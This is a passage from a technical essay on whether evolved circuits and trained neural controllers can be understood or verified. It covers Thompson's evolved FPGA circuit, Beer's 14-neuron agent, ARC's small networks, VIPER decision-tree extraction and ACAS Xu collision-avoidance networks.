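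Engineers avoid such totals in ordinary systems by choosing a coarser description. The same network scores 1 if it is counted as one component with one bad output that reaches one actuator, and 7 if it is counted layer by layer, with the inputs as a component and one failure for each. Sheard and colleagues leave open how the measure should change as a design becomes more detailed. The coarser count is legitimate for pumps and computers because a designer gave each component a job and can say what would count as its failure. To use the score of 7, a reviewer would have to know what the third layer is supposed to deliver to the fourth, and nobody decided that when the network was trained.

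## A circuit evolved without a designer's abstractions

Electronic circuits can also lack parts with assigned jobs. Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that nobody designed. Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer try circuits on a real chip, score their behaviour and vary the best. The final circuit did its job with very few components, and some of them affected the output although no wire connected them to the rest.

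### The chip and the search

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit people can change by writing to its memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had a 64 × 64 grid of small cells, each linked to its four neighbours. Bits in the memory set what a cell does with its inputs (it might output "on" only if two inputs are both on) and which signals it sends to which neighbour. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Each cell took 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. There are 2^1800 such strings, a 542-digit number. None of them could damage the chip, so the computer could try any of them.

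The computer searched with a *genetic algorithm*, a procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. The first generation was 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best string had on average twice as many offspring as the one ranked in the middle. It usually bred a new string by joining the first part of one parent to the rest of another. It then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string at random.

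The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Both tones were square waves, which switch between on and off. This is easy with a clock. If the clock ticks a million times a second, each "on" phase lasts 500 ticks for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one, so a circuit only has to check whether the count passes 100. Thompson supplied no clock or external timing components. Each cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle lasts 100,000 nanoseconds for the fast tone and a million for the slow one. If everything were slowed down so that a cell took up to a second to react, the fast cycle would last about five and a half hours and the slow one more than two days. According to Thompson, many people thought the task was impossible.

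To score a circuit, the equipment played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. If i_t is the total for burst t, then

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ i_t (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ i_t (10 kHz bursts) |.

Thompson gave the constants k₁ and k₂ slightly different values so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, small measurement effects raised the score of these circuits enough that the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, also failed. Thompson stresses that the search needs a score that rises with even very small improvements.

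In the first generation no circuit showed any ability at the task, and the best one put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit was roughly copying its input. By generation 650 the best circuit's output stayed high for the slow tone, apart from occasional dips, but still copied the fast one. At generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, although rare stray pulses continued until about generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, about 250,000 five-second tests in all, and saw no further change. The experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project.

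### What designers rule out

A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors. Its output can take any voltage between two extremes but usually moves quickly to one or the other, so designers describe it as on or off. This lets them use logic instead of physics, but the description holds only if the brief in-between voltages never influence anything.

The parts of a clocked circuit act on one another's signals only at each tick, after the voltages have had time to settle, so an analyst can list the circuit's states and step from one to the next without considering what happens between ticks. Designers also divide the circuit into modules so that they can check one at a time.

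*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) points out that these simplifications restrict what people can build. If a designer's model leaves out some property of the hardware, the designer has to keep that property from affecting the result. Thompson explains that without such restrictions, a designer would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the circuit. The genetic algorithm needed no equations because the computer measured what each circuit did.

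Selection therefore did not favour circuits for behaving digitally. By generation 2,550 the best circuit was producing waveforms that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Its cells were working as amplifiers in loops, with signals circulating continuously.

### Cells that mattered without a connection

The final circuit had many feedback loops and no obvious modules. Thompson first removed everything that had no path to the output, which left about half the cells and wires. He then looked for the largest set of cells he could clamp (fix at a constant output) without harming performance. A program clamped cells at random, retested the circuit and kept each clamp that did no detectable damage. Some clamps did too little damage to detect individually but a noticeable amount together, so Thompson finished the job by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a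 time.

Only 32 cells remained. He claims that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon for the same problem, though he concedes that a genius might prove him wrong.

Some of these cells had no connected path to the output. When Thompson clamped one of them, the circuit emitted stray pulses or responded late to a change of tone. The circuit used wires that ran through another cell, but that cell's own output was not connected to anything. Clamping that output still severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A reviewer who checked every connection on the circuit diagram would have missed their influence.

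The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search, the chip had stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the fast tone began to drop out briefly. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the slow tone began to jump up.

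Next he loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old position lost about 7% of its score, although another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfection. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. The design also worked less well on a second chip of the same model.

### What analysis could and could not explain

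By 1999, Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, had worked out most of how the circuit functioned. Retellings such as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* dwell on the apparently unnecessary parts that turned out to be essential, and readers can easily come away thinking that nobody ever understood it.

They first treated the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram showed that whenever the input was on, it forced certain gates to fixed values, which broke every loop in A and B. Both parts would stop changing within 20 nanoseconds and stay that way until the input went off. Part C was a loop that held the output steady.

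When they fed in single pulses, they found that the output changed only after a pulse ended. Within 200 nanoseconds of that moment, the output had settled at the right value for the pulse's length. The pulses lasted 50 or 500 microseconds, and the circuit somehow measured that time while appearing to do nothing.

Thompson and Layzell did not believe this at first and looked for hidden activity in several ways. They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during a pulse. Routing internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour, but they managed to observe every loop while the circuit was working and saw no activity. They also built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too short to see from outside, but it caught none.

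They then tried to reproduce the circuit in a computer simulation and with separate small chips. Neither version distinguished the tones, even when they varied the delays and stray capacitances in the simulation. The original circuit measured the pulse using a physical property of the FPGA that neither version had.

In the records of the search, the earliest ancestor that responded to frequency produced an oscillation after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not have mattered, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

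From this evidence, Thompson and Layzell could explain most of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation vary with the pulse's length. Parts B and C convert this difference into a steady output. The conversion, which Thompson and Layzell successfully simulated, depends on exact delays in the signals leaving part A. The unconnected cells all lay on or next to those signals' paths, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as tampering with the cells.

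The researchers could not explain how part A's starting condition came to depend on the pulse's length. They had ruled out hidden circuit activity and self-heating, among other mechanisms, and guessed that an unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a later paper by Bird and Layzell, still described this as only a possibility.

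Thompson and Layzell argued that an engineer can get useful answers about an evolved circuit without a complete explanation of it. Such a circuit may have no parts with separate functions, so they preferred precise questions to a general demand for understanding. One question was whether the circuit would keep working. Some simple systems run normally for a long time and then change abruptly, and a five-second test would almost certainly miss this. The logic diagram gave some reassurance, because every "on" phase of the input returns the gates to the same state, a thousand times a second for the slow tone. They concluded that such long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely.

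That answers a narrow question well, but it does not cover slow changes in the unexplained effect itself, for example as the chip ages. Nobody could calculate those changes without knowing what the effect was.

### Whether a design needs parts with jobs

Before the tone experiment, Thompson and colleagues had argued that many complex systems have no nearly independent modules, or that it is unclear where to draw the boundaries between them. Artificial evolution can work without such a division as long as there is a way to score the whole system. They cite living things as proof that the approach can work.

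Thompson and colleagues had two smaller demonstrations. In simulation, they evolved a network of up to 100 logic gates towards a slow, regular oscillation. The best random network oscillated at 18 MHz and the best evolved one at 4 kHz, although its gates were no slower. A program that looked for modules in the evolved network found no significant ones. They also evolved a controller that kept a two-wheeled robot away from walls. A conventional design would have had timers for the two sonar sensors, a central processor and separate circuits to drive the motors. The evolved controller used 32 bits of memory and a few other components, and it took the raw sonar pulses and drove the motors directly. They could draw a complete diagram of its states, yet they say it would have been "very difficult to predict the behaviour from the diagram" because so much depended on feedback through the motors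 and the room.

These examples show that a search can find working systems without first decomposing the problem, but they do not help anyone who must show in advance that a particular system will work. In the simulated oscillator, for example, each gate had its own fixed delay, and when the experimenters assigned new delays at random, the network did no better than a randomly generated one.

Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, defend the opposite instinct. Their example is a bridge that another group had evolved, and they do not discuss Thompson's circuit. They show a picture of the bridge, a tangle without recognisable arches or pillars, and ask whether the reader would walk across it. They expect the answer to be no. Part of the reluctance is unfamiliarity, but they think it also has a rational basis. Conventional methods rest on well-understood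 theories, and engineers know when those theories hold, but nobody has comparable knowledge about an evolved design.

In an invented example, an engineer trains a neural network to recognise troublemakers' faces at the entrance to a city hall. It succeeds 98.5% of the time in the laboratory but only 2.3% of the time on its first day in use. The engineer eventually traces the failure to the lighting, but cannot explain it in terms of the network's units and weights, and the only remedy is to retrain the network on the spot. Ronald and Sipper conclude that products made by such methods need extremely rigorous testing, and that companies should review the tests before approving a product.

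Their diagnosis is better than their remedy. Testing can establish a good deal about a face scanner, but it can't establish failure rates as low as aviation requires. The testers would also have to think of including the lighting at city hall.

### An oscillator that became a radio

The people who wrote the score for Layzell's next circuits also overlooked something. He wanted to evolve circuits from individual transistors on a board that he could examine more easily than an FPGA. Layzell (1998) explains in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA. His board connected components through programmable switches. In one experiment, he installed ten transistors and tried to evolve a circuit that oscillated steadily at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally provide the timing.

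Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also gave credit for a strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. Bird and Layzell think these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. If someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

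The circuits had satisfied the scoring rule, so the rule was at fault. They would have had nothing to amplify in a room without computers.

Even the real oscillators could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the design restored the oscillation whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current leaked through the instrument. Swapping a transistor for another of the same type could change the frequency by 30%. Bird and Layzell accept that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand, but object that it would also remove the advantages of unconventional design. An accidental radio was a successful result for their purposes because they were interested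 in how new sensors arise.

### Evolving for robustness

Thompson's remedy for fragility was to vary the conditions during the search. His 1996 plan was to test every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature, with a range of supply voltages. A circuit would score well only if it worked on all of them. He developed the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and called the apparatus the "Evolvatron". He and Layzell returned to the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), this time with robustness as an explicit aim.

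The plan can cover only a sample of conditions. Ten chips, ten temperatures and ten voltages make 1,000 combinations. Even with the ten chips running in parallel, testing each circuit under every combination would take 500 seconds instead of five, and a search with as many tests as the original would take about four years. If each chip stays at one temperature and voltage, the test still takes five seconds but covers only ten combinations. Thompson acknowledged that success was not certain, though he thought a search could be arranged so that general solutions were easier to find than specialised ones.

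Other groups found the same fragility. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reported evolved circuits whose frequencies varied with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. Xilinx then discontinued Thompson's type of chip, and manufacturers stopped publishing what the configuration bits of newer chips did, which largely halted this kind of research for almost two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter revived it in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), using a modern chip whose format other people had decoded. When they loaded an evolved oscillator onto three more chips of the same model, it produced nothing on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third.

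Evolution can work within designers' abstractions. In *Low Overhead Self-Checking Combinational and Sequential Circuits Designed by Evolution*, Garvie and Thompson used simulation to evolve digital circuits that detect certain faults in their own logic. These circuits used significantly fewer resources than hand-designed equivalents. So at least some of the savings from evolution do not depend on stray physical effects, and an engineer can check the resulting circuits with ordinary logic.

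### What carries over to neural networks

Most trained neural networks resemble these last circuits in one respect because they run as software on digital chips, whose designers have already suppressed the stray effects that Thompson's circuit used. Thompson and colleagues saw no benefit in evolving a fully clocked version of their robot controller in hardware, because it would have behaved exactly like a software version. A manufacturer can likewise copy a network's weights to another chip and get the same outputs, apart from small rounding differences. The physical device, the lowest level of such a controller, is therefore analysable by construction. This would not be true of a network built from analogue components and trained on the hardware itself.

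Digital hardware also makes the analyst's work easier. Thompson and Layzell sometimes destroyed the behaviour they were trying to measure, and their simulations could not reproduce it. An engineer can record every internal value of a software network without disturbing it, clamp any unit, and replay the same input as often as necessary. Engineers who save copies during training can also go back to earlier versions. These methods work best on small networks, including evolved ones, where a person can follow the individual units.

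A network running on clean hardware can still learn the wrong behaviour from a badly chosen score or a narrow set of training conditions. It can come to rely on the lighting in its training photographs, for example, even though it cannot pick up radio waves through its weights. Once the network controls a machine, its behaviour also depends on sensors, motors and surroundings that no chip designer has simplified.

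Thompson and Layzell could say what parts B and C of the tone circuit did and could measure how its output varied with frequency, but they could not explain the underlying physics. In a trained network, the gap in understanding is at a higher level, between the weights and the policy.

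## Neural controllers small or simple enough to read

The most direct way to make a network's policy understandable from its weights is to keep the network small, since a person may be able to follow every unit if there are only a dozen. Engineers can also arrange a network's wiring so that people can trace signals through it, or train a network in the usual way and then replace it with written rules. Researchers have built working controllers with all three methods, though mostly for simple tasks.

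### Fourteen neurons, taken apart

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer of Case Western Reserve University analysed a simulated agent that moves left and right while shapes fall towards it. The agent should end up underneath circles and well away from diamonds. It senses a shape through seven rays, each of which gives a stronger signal the closer the shape is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also feed one another, and these drive two motor neurons that push in opposite directions. Every neuron obeys the same kind of equation:

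τ_i ds_i/dt = −s_i + Σ_j w_ji σ(g_j(s_j + θ_j)) + I_i, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here s_i is the state of neuron i, I_i is any signal it receives from a ray, and w_ji is the strength of the connection from neuron j. The gain g_j and bias θ_j determine how neuron j's state translates into an output between 0 and 1. A neuron's state lags behind its inputs. If the inputs stayed constant, s_i would drift towards their total, and a larger time constant τ_i would make it drift more slowly.

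The network has 70 connections, but its left and right halves mirror each other, which leaves 36 independent weights. Beer set these and the other constants by artificial evolution. The best agent scored 97.08% on 10,000 random trials.

Beer first studied the agent from outside, as a psychologist might. The agent centres a falling shape in its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. For a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops, and for a diamond, the agent finally makes a large movement away. Beer tried other shapes and found that the agent responds mainly to width. Circles are 30 units wide and diamonds about 42. The agent catches shapes up to about 33 units wide and avoids most wider ones, but it also catches some about 40 units wide, which nobody had intended.

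To explain this, Beer treated the 14 neurons, the agent's horizontal position relative to the shape and the shape's height as one system with 16 variables. Nobody can draw a path through 16 dimensions, so he plotted a few variables at a time until he found three that gave a clear picture. During a fall, the agent's sweeps carry the shape across the centre of its view several times. A circle comes to rest there at the fourth crossing. Widening the shape makes the sweeps happen earlier, so the shape no longer comes to rest at the fourth crossing but can at the third. Beer reasoned that still wider shapes should come to rest at the second crossing and then the first. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both of these extra ranges of width in which the agent catches them.

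To explain the sweeps, he then calculated the horizontal speed that the network would settle into if a shape stayed still, for every position the shape could occupy. The map has zones that bring the shape towards the centre, zones that drive it away, and a central zone of no movement. Because the neurons lag, the agent overshoots the centre and turns back. It catches a shape when it runs out of this "neuronal inertia" inside the central zone. For a wider shape, the zones that drive it away are larger and begin higher up, so the shape usually leaves before the agent can stop.

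Finally, Beer traced the map to individual neurons. When a shape covers the middle five rays or all seven, the inhibitory connections outweigh the excitatory ones and silence the interneurons, which creates the still zone. In the last sweep under a circle, interneuron 12 also shuts off interneuron 9, which had been driving the movement. If that was right, cutting the connection between them at that moment should make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle, which is what happened when he cut it.

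This sort of understanding reveals faults that random trials would miss. For example, the agent cannot avoid catching a diamond that starts exactly over its centre, because nothing in its symmetrical network makes it move one way rather than the other. Ten thousand random starting positions would almost certainly not include the exact centre.

Beer says that fully characterising the 16-dimensional system is "quite impossible", and he concentrated on the small part of it that the agent visits. He found no neuron or group of neurons that stood for "circle", "corner" or width. He also found no moment of decision, since swapping the shape as it fell could change the outcome until very late in the fall. He could explain the units and the closed loop, but there were no internal features with recognisable functions between those two levels. The agent still meets the middle requirement, because the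 closed loop is analysable.

The philosopher Andy Clark, in his commentary *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the work "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling." The analysis took a lot of effort for a network of 14 neurons. Beer presented parts of it in 1996, and the full version, published in 2003, takes up 35 journal pages. It covers a single agent, and Beer left open whether other agents evolved for the same task work the same way.

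### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

A stricter test of understanding is whether someone can calculate a network's error rate from its weights. Beer's account explains why his agent makes particular mistakes, but he measured the 97.08% by running trials. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, applies the stricter test in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers, mainly weights). These networks perform small calculations and do not control anything, so they avoid the complications of a closed loop.

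One family of networks reads a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second-largest. The smallest network reads two numbers, so it outputs the position of the smaller one. It has two hidden units and ten parameters. ARC worked out from its weights how such a network should operate and then built a perfect version by hand.

Suppose the perfect version reads 3 and then 5. Its units output zero whenever their total input is negative. After the first number, unit A holds 3 and unit B holds 0. At the next step, A becomes max(0, −A + B + 5) = 2 and B becomes max(0, A − B − 5) = 0, where both formulas use the old values of A and B. The score for the first position is A − B = 2 and the score for the second is B − A = −2, so the network correctly picks the first. In general, after the second number, A holds the amount by which that number exceeds the first, and B holds the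 amount by which it falls short.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, but some of its coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of random trials.

ARC also requires an explanation to be compact, because a case-by-case list of the network's behaviour would not explain it. ARC measures compactness by counting, in bits, the facts about the particular weights that the analyst had to check. For the ten-parameter network the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the weights and the sizes of some of them, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for the near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches how precisely training had to select the weights, and so considers the network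 fully understood.

The method soon becomes hard to apply as networks grow. The behaviour of the ten-parameter network falls into six regions, each with its own simple formula, and an analyst can check all six. The number of regions grows exponentially as the network processes more numbers. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work and thinks that it "more-or-less" understands the result. ARC made its next serious attempt on a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. It found that one of the network's 16 hidden units approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and that another stores how much the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. ARC could describe five units this way. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the errors in the approximations build up.

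ARC could nevertheless design a network for the same ten-number task, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99% of the time. People can thus understand a task well enough to design a network that beats a trained one and still be unable to explain the trained one. In his talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), ARC researcher Jacob Hilton described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". He proposed the more modest goal of estimating a network's performance from its weights at least as accurately as random trials can with the same amount of computing. ARC says achieving even this for the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough.

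### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

The networks in ARC's collection got their structure from training. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a wiring plan that was chosen before training and "loosely inspired" by the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Signals pass in stages from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to a motor output. The neurons resemble Beer's, except that each one's time constant changes with its input.

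The task was to keep a car in its lane. The control network has 19 neurons, and 253 connections link them to one another and to 32 input features. A reader has to follow only about a quarter of the 969 connections there would be if every feature and every neuron fed all 19 neurons.

Synced (2020), a technology news site, reports that the small network's errors were comparable to those of three larger kinds of network. The complete system was 63 times smaller than the leading convolutional network, the usual kind for processing images. Its control part had 970 times fewer connections than that of an LSTM, a common type of network with memory.

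The LSTM did best in the passive test, in which each network had to predict the correct steering from recorded data. But Lechner and colleagues found that it did not drive properly when they disturbed its input during driving, while the 19-neuron network was more robust. A low error on recordings is weak evidence of how well a network will drive, because a steering mistake affects the next camera image only in live driving.

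In AIhub's *new sparse rnn architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that people can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that the network attends to the kerbside and the horizon. The team plotted each neuron's activity against the steering angle, which shows, for example, which neurons are active in sharp left turns. These plots are a good start, but a neuron can be active during left turns without causing them. Beer's analysis of interneurons 9 and 12 was convincing because he predicted what would happen if he cut the link.

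The 19 neurons are also only the last part of the system. A convolutional network first reduces the camera image to the 32 features. According to TU Wien Informatics, the department where Lechner and Hasani had worked on the method, the system has about 75,000 trainable parameters. Even at four parameters per connection, the 253 connections would account for only about 1,000 of them. Nearly all of the rest are in the layers that process the image, which are as opaque as in any other image network. The network learned the 32 features during training, and nobody assigned them meanings. A reader can follow a feature's path to the steering, but still has to find out what the feature responds to. If the image layers mistake a shadow for the kerb, all 19 neurons can work as their labels suggest and still steer the car off the road.

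### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Anyone can follow one, but trees are difficult to train directly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and then use it to teach a tree. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

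1. Train a network until it performs the task well.
2. Let the network perform the task several times. Record the states it meets and the action it takes in each.
3. Draw a new sample from these records, with more copies of the states in which a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
5. Let the tree perform the task, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. Add these records to the old ones and return to step 3.
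6. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

Step 5 is necessary because a tree makes mistakes that lead to states the network never visits. In those states the tree would otherwise have no example to follow.

For step 3, VIPER weights each state s by

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller takes action a once and the network then takes over. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action once. Suppose a controller must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart and earns one point per time step. With 150 steps left and the pole upright, a wrong push might lose 1 point, because the next push can correct it. If the pole is about to fall, a wrong push loses all 150. VIPER samples the second state 150 times as often as the first.

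An older method, DAGGER, treats all mistakes alike and produces much larger trees than VIPER. In the video game Pong, DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes (questions and actions together) for a perfect score, whereas VIPER needed 769. Bastani and colleagues also prove a better performance guarantee for VIPER's way of weighting mistakes, but it does not cover decision trees, for which VIPER relies on a rule of thumb. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance, so the method makes them larger than the task requires.

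For the pole, a tree with just three nodes earned the maximum score of 200. It had one question and two actions. The following tree is an invented example of that form:

- Is the pole rotating to the right?
  - If yes, push the cart to the right.
  - If no, push the cart to the left.

Pushing the cart to the right rotates the pole to the left. Suppose each push changes the rotation by 17 degrees per second, and an upright pole is rotating to the right at 5 degrees per second. The tree pushes right, and the pole rotates left at 12 degrees per second. The tree then pushes left, and the pole rotates right at 5 again. The pole rocks back and forth around the upright position. Its weight adds a little to its rotation whenever it leans, so it may still fall eventually.

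The tree's faults are as easy to see as its rule. It does not use the cart's position, so nothing stops the cart from running off the end of its track. It also pushes at full strength at every step, so the cart can never come to rest. Bastani and colleagues found a similar problem with their own pole controllers. Neither the network nor the tree was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the target, because the score rewarded only keeping the pole up.

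They got a stable tree by replacing the teacher with a classical controller calculated from the equations of motion, and by letting each leaf of the tree contain a simple formula instead of a fixed push. To prove stability, they looked for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always decreasing as the system runs. The proof took 3.9 seconds and covers every start in which all four measurements (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed) are within 0.03 of zero.

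Bastani and colleagues obtained these results for the trees that they extracted from networks:

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What they established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The repaired controller never loses |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five game states can change before the action does |
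| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | No proof attempted |

The proof for the pole covers only 10 of the 200 steps, and it relies on a linear approximation to the equations of motion.

The result for a simplified version of Pong is more impressive. A ball bounces around a box, and the player loses if the paddle at the bottom misses it. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the box, it returns there within 40 steps. If that always holds, the game can go on forever, so a proof covering 40 steps is enough. They used a program that searches for counterexamples, and it found one. When the ball started near the side of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The decision tree controlling the paddle had scored perfectly in 50 test games despite this fault. They could see which part of the tree was responsible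 and fixed it by adding one question at the top. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. After either change, the program proved that no counterexamples remained.

The original network did not make this mistake, so copying it into a tree introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues point out that nobody could tell whether the network had other faults.

Proofs can be much faster for trees than for networks. For five game states in Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how much the measurements could change without changing the tree's action. Each calculation took less than three seconds. A leading tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

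### When a readable tree is too big to understand

The tree for the half-cheetah scored only about 4% less than the network, but it has 9,757 nodes, of which 4,878 are questions and 4,879 are outcomes. A reader can find out what the controller will do next by answering at least about a dozen questions. But reading one rule at a time doesn't show whether the half-cheetah will fall over, because its movement depends on many outcomes in succession, each of which changes the measurements for the next. Two consecutive steps allow up to 24 million pairs of outcomes, although the half-cheetah's mechanics will rule out most of them.

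*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes explainable policies from interpretable ones. VIPER's trees are explainable because a person can always list the rules that led to an action, but the deep ones are not interpretable because a person could not work through the computation unaided. Some other methods learn readable policies without a teacher, but they need either carefully designed building blocks or a large language model that tries to explain the result.

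In VIPER's results for Atari Pong, the last improvement in performance required a much larger and less readable tree. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21, while a perfect score took 769 nodes, six times as many. Most people would accept the smaller tree for a game, but in a safety-critical controller, the rare situations that account for the extra nodes may be the ones that matter most.

### Whether readable controllers must perform worse

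In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that, contrary to common belief, people often don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a person's age or criminal record. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from a county in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

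Rudin also has a general reason to expect such models to exist. If many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Finding it may take more computing and expert knowledge than training a black box. But she thinks the effort is worthwhile for serious decisions, because a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If it were, people could use it instead of the black box.

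VIPER fits this last argument well because its tree replaces the network, so the tree doesn't need to describe the network accurately. The results for the pole and both versions of Pong also support Rudin, since the trees lost no performance. ARC's hand-built network for the ten-number task is further evidence that an understandable solution can be better than a trained one, although the hand-built network needed more hidden units.

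The half-cheetah result seems to count against her view, but not decisively, because VIPER copies one particular network and a simple controller might run in a completely different way. But an argument that a simple controller probably exists is of little use to an engineer who cannot find one.

A more serious difficulty is that most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something. By contrast, a small colour camera image of 200 by 100 pixels consists of 60,000 numbers, none of which is enough on its own to locate the road. A decision tree could test whether pixel 7,312 is brighter than some value, but the result would change if the camera moved slightly, and a reader would learn nothing from the test. VIPER's Pong tree avoided the problem because it received seven measurements that the researchers had extracted from the image, such as the position and speed of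 the ball. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model of the system in terms of such measurements anyway.

A few lines of code can find Pong's white ball on its dark background. Nobody has written comparable code that reliably finds pedestrians in the rain, so engineers train networks to do it. Rudin discusses image networks that support a classification with comparisons between parts of a picture and examples from training, such as the head of a known species of bird. People can inspect those comparisons, but the networks still use deep convolutional layers to compute which parts look alike.

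## Collision-avoidance networks: proving properties without understanding the mechanism

If a network is too large to read and nobody can replace it with rules, its makers can still try to prove that it has stated properties, which is all the weak requirement demands. Unlike testing, a proof covers every input in a given range, including those nobody thought to try. Researchers developing such proofs have often practised on a set of small networks that tell a drone which way to turn when another aircraft approaches.

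### From a table to 45 networks

All large airliners must carry TCAS, a system developed in response to mid-air collisions. ACAS X is its planned successor, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (the drone need not turn), a weak left or weak right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or strong right turn (3 degrees per second).

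A computer worked out in advance which of these advisories would best reduce the risk of collision in each situation without too many unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a table. The designers did not write rules for choosing between the advisories. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware.

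Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The prototype uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and gives every advisory a score. The system then issues the advisory with the lowest score. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes of memory.

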